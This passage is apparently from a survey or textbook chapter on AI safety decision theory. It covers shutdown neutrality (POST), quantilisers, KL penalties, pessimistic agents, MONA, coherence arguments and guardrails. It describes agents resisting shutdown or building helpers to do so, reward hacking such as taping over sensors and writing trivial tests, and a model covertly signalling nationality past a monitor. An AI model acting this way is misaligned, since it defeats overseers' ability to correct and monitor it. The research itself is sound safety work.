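If the plan is more likely good than bad, the robot gains by waiting only when *e* is below 1 − *p*, meaning that the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Acting without waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

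Deference may therefore be temporary. After a year of watching its owner, the robot might be 95% sure that she wants the desks moved. If it thinks she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, it will move them without asking. That is fine if the 95% is justified, but the robot can only choose among the candidate utility functions its designers gave it. If none of them includes vases, it can become certain of the wrong function and treat her objections as mistakes.

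Soares and colleagues raised a similar problem a year earlier. Suppose an agent has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

An agent that is sure of its goal may still have other doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows its owner's utility function exactly may lack some fact that she knows. Clark likewise limits his argument to agents that are sure of both their goal and their own competence.

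### No preference between longer and shorter runs

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a game in which the robot is unsure what people want. It also requires the robot's preferences about its task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. Thornley tries to separate the two by changing the structure of the agent's preferences.

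Under exact compensation, a slight improvement to either working or shutdown gives the agent a preference again. Thornley wants a lack of preference that survives such improvements. For example, you might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Your preferences are then *incomplete*, because assigning each flavour a single number cannot represent these choices.

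Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent can prefer the trajectory with better results when two trajectories have the same length. It chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them is.

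An agent that resisted shutdown at random would be useless. But Thornley argues that in real situations every action leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. He proves that if the agent also won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between options it has no preference between, it will turn down a plan whenever another does better for some shutdown time and worse for none. His example is a badly aligned agent that cares only about making paperclips.

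| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length. With some further conditions, the agent maximises the second of these sums instead of the first:

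$$\sum_l P(l \mid a)\,u_l(a) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_l u_l(a)$$

where *u_l(a)* is the expected utility of action *a* if the agent runs for *l* steps. The probability of each length has dropped out. Thornley compares this to how you might behave if you were certain that you couldn't affect when you die. You would still invest for the future and avoid serious injury. The cleaning robot would still recharge its battery, because only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory.

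The proof applies only if resisting shutdown makes the agent worse off for at least one trajectory length and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resisting uses time and energy. One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient place for the factory.

### Tests of the training method

Researchers train such agents by lowering the reward each time an agent repeats a length. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley et al. first tried this on simple agents that collect coins in grid worlds (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended it to neural networks and language models (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026).

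An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a rerun of the language-model tests, after the order of the options turned out to have partly driven the earlier results. The randomness score runs from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for a coin toss. Four language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 after the training and nearly always chose the better work available at their chosen length.

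In a harder test, the models could make a later shutdown more likely, but only by accepting lower scores. In one question, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, and the chance of an early shutdown was 65%. Writing a script would cut that chance to 25% but lower both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but the theory predicts that a neutral agent will refuse to write it.

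Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new training lowered the share of answers in which models gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where the gain from doing so was small. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the theory requires agents never to make this trade and the models only answered written questions.

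### What neutrality costs

An agent that ignores the chance of shutdown can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it then stays on. The chance of shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The agent ignores this difference in risk and steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down, because it won't resist, and retrain it to avoid theft.

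The agent may also arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown. Suppose it will soon learn from a coin toss whether staying on would be profitable. In one such case, a helper that blocks shutdown only if the toss is favourable would raise average earnings in the longer runs from $2.50 to $3.33 and leave earnings in the shorter runs unchanged. A neutral agent would build the helper if it were cheap enough. Once the agent knows the result of the toss, it no longer has a reason to pay for resistance.

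These choices violate *independence*, the rule that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change which is better. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that agents with sufficiently rich incomplete preferences can't satisfy both independence and another plausible rule, negative dominance. Under that rule, an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Thornley keeps negative dominance and gives up independence. He acknowledges that someone could exploit agents that violate independence through a series of trades, and that this might lead the agents to change their own preferences. He expects such changes to be difficult, use up resources and be easy for people to notice.

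POST doesn't guarantee that new agents built by the agent will allow shutdown either. The agent will build helpers if doing so gives it a better outcome at every trajectory length. Exact copies would share its neutrality. Other kinds of helper might not, but it wouldn't be worth the agent's effort to hide them, so people would have a good chance of spotting them.

Thorstad objects that this safety reduces performance. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length of each run, so an agent can get a perfect score while missing any number of coins that a longer run would have let it collect. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. For example, a neutral cleaning robot wouldn't spend a minute asking for an extra hour, even if its owner would gladly agree. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the robot is to resist shutdown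 without the training, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments don't settle this.

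## Choosing plans without maximising the score

An agent with neutral preferences about shutdown still picks the plan with the highest score among those it can compare, so it favours plans whose scores are too high. Designers could keep the score but change how the planner uses it.

### Satisficing

A *satisficing* planner accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. This is meant to remove the reason to search for extreme plans. Suppose the cleaning robot's threshold is 8 units of dust. The careful plan scores 8, the fast plan that might break a vase scores 9.4, and taping over the dust sensor scores 12. All three pass, so the robot's choice depends on which plan it considers first. Raising the threshold to 11 makes the problem worse, because only taping over the sensor would then pass.

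*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions another objection, which is that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser because that can be an extremely effective way to reach the threshold.

A satisficer could also choose at random among the acceptable plans. Raising the threshold then means selecting more strictly on a proxy, and Kwa and colleagues proved that this can lose all its benefit if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Designers seldom know enough about how the largest errors behave to set a safe threshold.

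### Quantilising

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* draws its plans from a source that the designers trust. It works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans the cleaning staff might use, each with the probability that they would use it.
2. Rank the plans by expected utility.
3. Keep the highest-scoring plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability.
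4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With *q* = 1 the robot imitates the staff. As *q* shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to things the staff might do.

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantiliser. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative, then

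$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

If *q* = 0.01 and the expected harm under the trusted distribution is 0.001, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful, or why.

Suppose the staff would cover the sensor in 1 job out of 1,000, and that covering it does one unit of harm and scores higher than anything else they do.

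| *q* | Chance that the robot covers the sensor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 or less | 100% |

The average score rises with each row of the table. Demski and Garrabrant warn that designers can keep adjusting this setting, apparently improving performance, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

The online essay *when to use quantilization* explains that a quantiliser achieves the highest expected score possible under a given limit on how much any plan's probability may rise, because it raises the top plans' probabilities as far as the limit allows. Best-of-*n* sampling obeys a similar limit. It can only return one of its *n* samples, so it raises no plan's probability more than *n*-fold. With normally distributed scores and *n* = 100, best-of-*n* sampling averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 averages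 2.67 under the same limit on harm.

### When the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that whatever the score leaves out is harmful. Suppose half of the staff's plans disturb meetings, a hidden loss of 10, and the other half please people in ways the score doesn't record, a hidden gain of 10. The hidden effects average zero, but if the disruptive plans also remove the most dust, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 will use only those and lose 10 every time. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either imitation or maximising has a better guarantee than quantilising.

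Carey also tested quantilisers on three games with faulty scores, using recordings of people playing. One score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that score fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximising agents in all three games. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey had to approximate the trusted distribution from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, which may partly explain why they did worse.

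Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The obvious sources are recordings of people and models trained to predict what people would do. But a very accurate model may put nearly all the probability on one action, which leaves the quantiliser almost nothing to choose between. A less accurate model offers more options, but some of them come from its prediction errors.

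Even choosing uniformly at random can help if bad options are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that picks at random among states with a high reported reward. If 100 states have a reported reward of at least 0.9 and one of those rewards is false, the agent's average true reward is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. A maximiser might choose the state with the false reward and get no true reward. The random agent gives up reported reward, possibly a great deal if tampering yields much more of it than honest work.

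Quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated decisions, according to MIRI. Suppose a fire starts only if the robot does something unusual three times in a row. The staff do it 1% of the time, so their risk of causing a fire is one in a million. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 that chooses each action separately could do it 10% of the time, which raises the risk to one in 1,000. Choosing a whole three-step plan at once would limit the increase to tenfold, but the trusted distribution would then have to cover whole plans.

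Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. This answer is good for a cleaner but weaker for a system that imitates programmers, who often write programs that maximise scores.

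### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Developers of language models usually let the system maximise, but subtract a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted policy *π*₀. The penalty is the KL divergence used earlier to measure how far answers had drifted. The system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \quad\text{which gives}\quad \pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta}$$

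where *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose again that the staff cover the sensor in 1 job out of 1,000, for a score of 12, and that everything else they do scores 9.4. With *β* = 1, the robot covers the sensor 1.3% of the time. With *β* = 0.5 it does so 15% of the time, and with *β* = 0.25, 97%.

This limit, unlike a quantiliser's, fails if the score is high enough. If an error gave the tape a score of 100, the robot would use the tape almost every time even with *β* = 1, whereas a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would still use it only 10% of the time.

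Kwa and colleagues' result that the penalty can't contain heavy-tailed errors rests on this weakness. A policy can behave normally almost all the time and occasionally produce something with an extremely high score. If it exceeds a score of *t* with probability 10/*t*, those rare cases add at least 10 to its average score. The size of the penalty depends on how rare such scores are under the trusted policy. The table compares errors that exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³ with errors that follow a standard normal distribution.

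| Score exceeded, *t* | How often | KL divergence, power-law errors | KL divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

With power-law errors, the policy can gain the extra 10 points with almost no penalty while being no more useful than before. With normal errors, the penalty for raising the score this way grows as the scores get more extreme.

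Existing reward models seem to be closer to the normal case. For one of them, the highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33. A language model that produced this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. They also note that other policies score well under the penalty too, so training may not find the bad ones. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the bad policies, but a stock-trading agent limited this way would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

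A penalty can also fail because the trusted policy is only an imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a good predictor gives some probability to many different behaviours in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the robot enters a new kind of building, and its model of the staff gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that they would cover every sensor from then on. If the robot does exactly that, its total KL divergence from the model is at most log 1,000, about 6.9, however long it runs. After a few sensors have been covered, the model predicts that more will be, so covering another adds almost nothing to the penalty.

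Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealised predictor. After any event that is simple to describe and has never happened before, some policy gets nearly the highest possible score with a small lifetime penalty, even if the people the predictor imitates would never act that way. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found. When Cohen and colleagues tested the language model Mixtral, it tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and reinforcement learning exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that present systems are too weak to show the exact failure they theorised.

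### Pessimism about the world model

A planner can also act on the worst forecast it finds plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that takes its most probable world models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction *β*, then follows

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where *M_β* is that set of models and *V* the expected reward of policy *π* in model *ν*. Suppose the robot has a new solvent.

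| World model | Weight | Dust removed with the solvent | Dust removed with the usual fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works very well | 0.70 | 12 | 8 |
| It works fairly well | 0.25 | 10 | 8 |
| It dissolves the carpet and ends the job | 0.05 | 0 | 8 |

An ordinary maximiser uses the solvent, which averages 10.9. A pessimist with *β* = 0.9 also uses the solvent, because the two most probable models are enough to reach 0.9 and the worse of them predicts 10. With *β* = 0.96, the pessimist must also include the carpet model, so it uses the usual fluid.

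An agent that judges actions by their worst case rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to estimate the score it would get by copying the mentor. It lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin. It also lets the mentor choose if its worst-case score is zero for every action.

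"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has described that event to it. Alongside the true model of the world, the agent considers a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can be evidence against the second model. As long as the agent keeps considering that model, every plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. A dogmatic prior could keep AIXI downstairs forever in the same way, but here the effect is deliberate.

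The probability of failure is at most (1 − *β*)/(*cw*), where *w* is the true model's starting weight and *c* is the twin's weight relative to it. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a *β* of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would raise *w* and so reduce the pessimism required.

In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and can get more, while almost never asking for help. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor picks by tossing a coin, the agent learns to favour heads. But the guarantee doesn't distinguish bad events from good ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new disaster will also avoid new kinds of success until the mentor demonstrates them. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the learning takes, and nobody can compute the agent's choices except with very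 simple sets of models. Penalising uncertainty in learned world models is a similar method that works in practice, but it lacks the guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. Their robot would stay close to an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, instead of one that spreads probability over everything it can't rule out. They could not test the proposal because this imitator also requires too much computation.

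### Approval of one step at a time

Covering a sensor earns the robot nothing at that moment. It pays because every later reading is better, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits the earlier step with those gains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step *i* on the second of these scores instead of the first:

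$$\sum_{j \geq i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \quad\text{becomes}\quad r_i + A_i$$

where *r_i* is the immediate reward and *A_i* an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the tape as cheating, only to see no use for it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that poor code would pass. When trained with MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't seen.

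In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

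In the last setting, an agent in a grid world could block a camera with one box to earn reward for pushing two boxes into a hole. Agents that planned far ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the hidden signals came back. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that just contains the expected answers, and the agent still has a reason to make each step look good to the overseer. MONA will also miss good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. For that reason they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early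 2025, when the possible harm was still limited.

### The dispute over optimising an evaluator

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't make an agent aim for a high evaluation. They imagine a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She could raise him to care about those things, or to care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. If he cares about her judgement, he will find more ways to win her approval without working as he gets cleverer, whereas if he cares about the work itself, he has no reason to fool her.

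The evaluator can be a procedure in the agent's own planning, so the argument doesn't depend on physical tampering. In another example, very capable people spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some possible plan would impair their thinking and make them write down an enormous number. An agent that searched all possible plans for the highest estimate would choose such a plan. This is the optimiser's curse with a search so large that it is bound to find the evaluator's worst mistake.

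Critics replied that instilling values directly leads to similar errors. The mother might end up with a child who values difficulty itself, taking ever harder courses and getting ever worse marks. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards an agent for producing the pictures, the agent may learn to value pictures. It would then pursue them as hard as any maximiser, and the trainer would see this as exploiting a loophole.

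Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because an agent with slightly wrong values isn't looking for the places where they differ from its designers' values. This difference is real, but it helps less when the error is large, as it is for the child who loves difficulty. The distinction is also hard to apply to an explicit planner. Its designers may want it to care about clean floors, but it picks the plan with the highest predicted score, so a large enough search will find the errors in its forecasts.

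Another reply was that an agent aware of the problem would avoid such a search. It could predict the results of a method of finding plans, as well as the results of each plan. It would then expect a search through every plan to end with one that fooled its own judgement, so it would consider a few sensible plans instead. Turner agrees, and says that he seldom considers more than three.

But something still has to select those few plans, and people, who also consider only a few, still fall for scams and join cults. The reply also applies only to an agent that wants real diamonds. An agent that wants only a high evaluation, as AIXI wants only reward, loses nothing by its own standards when it fools the evaluator.

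Some critics also worried that an agent that holds back from maximising would lose to a rival that doesn't hold back. Turner answers that searching every plan wastes computation, some of it on plans that exploit the searcher's weaknesses. Tests by Tian and colleagues support him for planners with a faulty learned model, because these planners sometimes produced worse plans when they searched longer. But they couldn't have told from their own forecasts when to stop.

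## Whether advanced AI systems will act as utility maximisers

The cleaning robot maximises a score because its designers built it to. Language models and many other systems have no explicit utility function. According to an argument that goes back to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, sufficiently capable systems will behave like maximisers anyway, because any other pattern of choices would let someone drain their resources. If that is right, the failures of explicit planners can help predict how advanced AI of any design will fail.

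### A money pump

Suppose the robot can hold one tool at a time. It prefers the brush to the mop, the sponge to the brush, and the mop to the sponge. It will give up one unit of battery charge each time it swaps its tool for one it prefers. A trader offers it three swaps.

| Swap | Tool held afterwards | Charge left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mop | 100 |
| Mop for brush | Brush | 99 |
| Brush for sponge | Sponge | 98 |
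| Sponge for mop | Mop | 97 |

The robot has its mop back and has lost three units of charge. It will accept the same offers again until its battery is flat. Such a series of trades is called a *money pump*. No set of utilities for the three tools fits these choices, because the mop would have to score higher than the sponge, the sponge higher than the brush, and the brush higher than the mop.

The general argument has three steps:

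1. A trader can lead any agent into a sure loss if its preferences break certain rules of consistency.
2. Developers and competition will make advanced AI systems very capable, and very capable systems will avoid sure losses.
3. An agent that keeps all the rules acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

Mathematicians have proved the third step for the following four rules:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
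- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better.

"As if" matters here. The agent needs no utility function inside it, as long as an observer could predict its choices with one.

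### Weak points in the premises

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose the robot would give up one unit of charge to avoid any risk of burning down the building, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. This preference is odd, but each unit the robot gives up removes some risk, so it never faces a guaranteed loss.

Money pumps against incomplete preferences work only if the agent ignores its own past choices. Suppose someone prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. She might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. She can prevent this while keeping her preferences incomplete by refusing any trade that would leave her with something worse than an option she has already given up.

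The second step assumes that exploitable preferences harm the agent that has them. They do harm only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Company boards show that the harm can be small. Three directors, each with consistent views, can vote two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote.

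Following the rules also doesn't protect a system against fraud or threats, and it takes effort that developers could use to make the system better at its job. Acting like a maximiser in every conceivable situation would require an impossible amount of computation. The argument therefore supports a weaker prediction, that training and competition will push systems towards consistency in situations they often meet, especially where inconsistency leads to large losses.

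### Everything maximises something

Even the robot in the money pump maximises some utility function, such as one that favours holding the brush after the first swap, the sponge after the second and the mop after the third. Any behaviour can be described this way, even that of a robot that only twitches, because an observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. So knowing that a system maximises some utility function doesn't help us predict what it will do, unless there are limits on what the function can depend on.

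The arguments about resisting shutdown assume that utility depends on what happens in the world, but it can also depend on the agent's actions. For example, a utility function might give a robot a point for doing whatever an ordinary planner would do, unless the planner would block the off switch. In that case, the robot gets the point for standing still. A robot that maximises this function is consistent and does not block the switch. An agent can also have a narrow set of options. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without considering an attack on its opponent's computer.

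Defenders can reply that developers want results, and that results are easier to score than conduct. A trading firm sees its profits every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. This is a good reason to expect systems that choose actions by their outcomes, but it rests on facts about training and business, and money-pump arguments add little to it.

### Utilities fitted to language models

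Language models offer a way to check whether consistency grows with ability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred, and the researchers presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

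$$\Phi(d), \quad\text{where}\quad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For the largest models, cycles like the robot's preferences over tools occurred in fewer than 1% of sets of three options, compared with 25% for random answers. For large models, the utility of a gamble was also close to the average utility of its outcomes.

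Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, though they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. Their most direct evidence is that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. That answer is still only a stated preference, since the model doesn't have to save a painting.

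*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choice more real by requiring 20 models to start work on whichever task they picked. More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). They also avoided tedious tasks more. Part of the trend in cycling came from weak models that tended to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could be due to chance.

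Models are less consistent when their answers have to agree in size as well as order. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a traveller or tenant to six models and asked what that person would pay. If a model's answers are $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, it should also rate the two as equally attractive to that person when the first costs $50 more. No single utility function fitted any model's answers. The typical error of the best fit was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

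### Why consistent answers don't show planning

A program that always preferred whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would never have cyclic preferences. A utility function would fit its choices perfectly, yet the program would do nothing to bring about the outcomes it preferred. Consistent answers show that a system can rank outcomes, but to show that it also plans, researchers have to find that it predicts what its actions will lead to and acts differently when those results change.

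Zhou and Ackerman came close to testing this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

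| What the prompt changed | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better or worse, but offering them outcomes they said they preferred made no measurable difference to how well they wrote. This may be because many of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, which is reason enough to write well. But Zhou and Ackerman report that the models wrote no better when offered preferred outcomes than when offered nothing.

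Models' preferences affect what they recommend. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) that five models advised users to donate to the recipients the models themselves ranked highly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no difference on longer tasks with tools, although the test was too small to detect a slight one. They think the preferences probably reflect associations learned from training data rather than the pursuit of goals. However, they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which gave the models little chance to plan.

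In one experiment, language models acted somewhat like utility maximisers, but what they seemed to maximise depended on the prompt. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, which had to diagnose patients or defer the decision and were asked separately how likely the illness was. It then estimated which penalties for missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals best explained each model's decisions. The best-fitting penalties matched 61% to 82% of decisions, whereas the penalties that the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. Stating a probability in the prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%, but also changed the fitted penalties.

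A system's choices can reflect how far ahead it plans as well as what it values. A language model that takes too much from a shared resource may be selfish, or may have failed to foresee that the resource would run out. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and planning depth from play in three games about cooperation. Preferences measured with standard choice tests did not consistently predict how the language models played, but a model of play fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others. Language models therefore seem to have some stable tendencies that standard choice tests miss.

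### Objective-driven AI

Some researchers want advanced systems to be explicit planners, so for these systems nobody needs an argument from money pumps. In the slides for his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), Yann LeCun proposed a form of model-predictive control that minimises a cost with two parts:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\; C(\hat s_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} G(\hat s_t)$$

Here *C* is the *task cost*, which measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and *G* is the sum of the *guardrail costs*, which penalise unsafe states at every step.

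The planning happens at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level might set the goal of reaching the airport, the next level the goal of getting a taxi, and the lowest level the goal of walking down to the street. Each level has its own guardrails.

LeCun describes the guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and says such systems would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He contrasts them with language models, which he considers uncontrollable. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability *e* of introducing an error, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer would be right only 37% of the time. The formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake, so it doesn't describe models that check and revise their work.

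AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is now trying to build such systems. In his April 2026 lecture, LeCun said they would be controllable and safe, and suggested uses in health care, manufacturing and aerospace. He also advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, and to use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted, to correct the world model or the part that estimates future costs.

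### The dispute over guardrails

One advantage of this design is that the planner applies its guardrails to every plan it considers, whereas a model trained to behave safely may stop doing so in an unfamiliar situation. Its designers can also add a guardrail without retraining the whole system.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that specifying the costs is the unsolved problem. The cleaning robot's designers would still have to think of vases and weight them correctly, just as they had to when writing the utility function. A guardrail cost of 5 per broken vase would be too small to make the robot give up the fast plan. An infinite cost would remove the problem of weighting, but it would break the continuity rule. The robot would give up any amount of cleaning to avoid the slightest risk to a vase, and if every plan carried some risk, the guardrail would assign the same infinite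 expected cost to reckless and careful plans.

Guardrails also depend on the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through a glass partition, a guardrail against collisions adds no penalty. LeCun's lecture presents DINO-WM and LeWM as examples of his approach, and Tian and colleagues found that planners exploited errors in both. Guardrails can still help when the model predicts danger, as it did before most of the collisions in Younger's experiments. LeCun also allows for planning against the worst case, which would help if the model could indicate where its predictions were unreliable.

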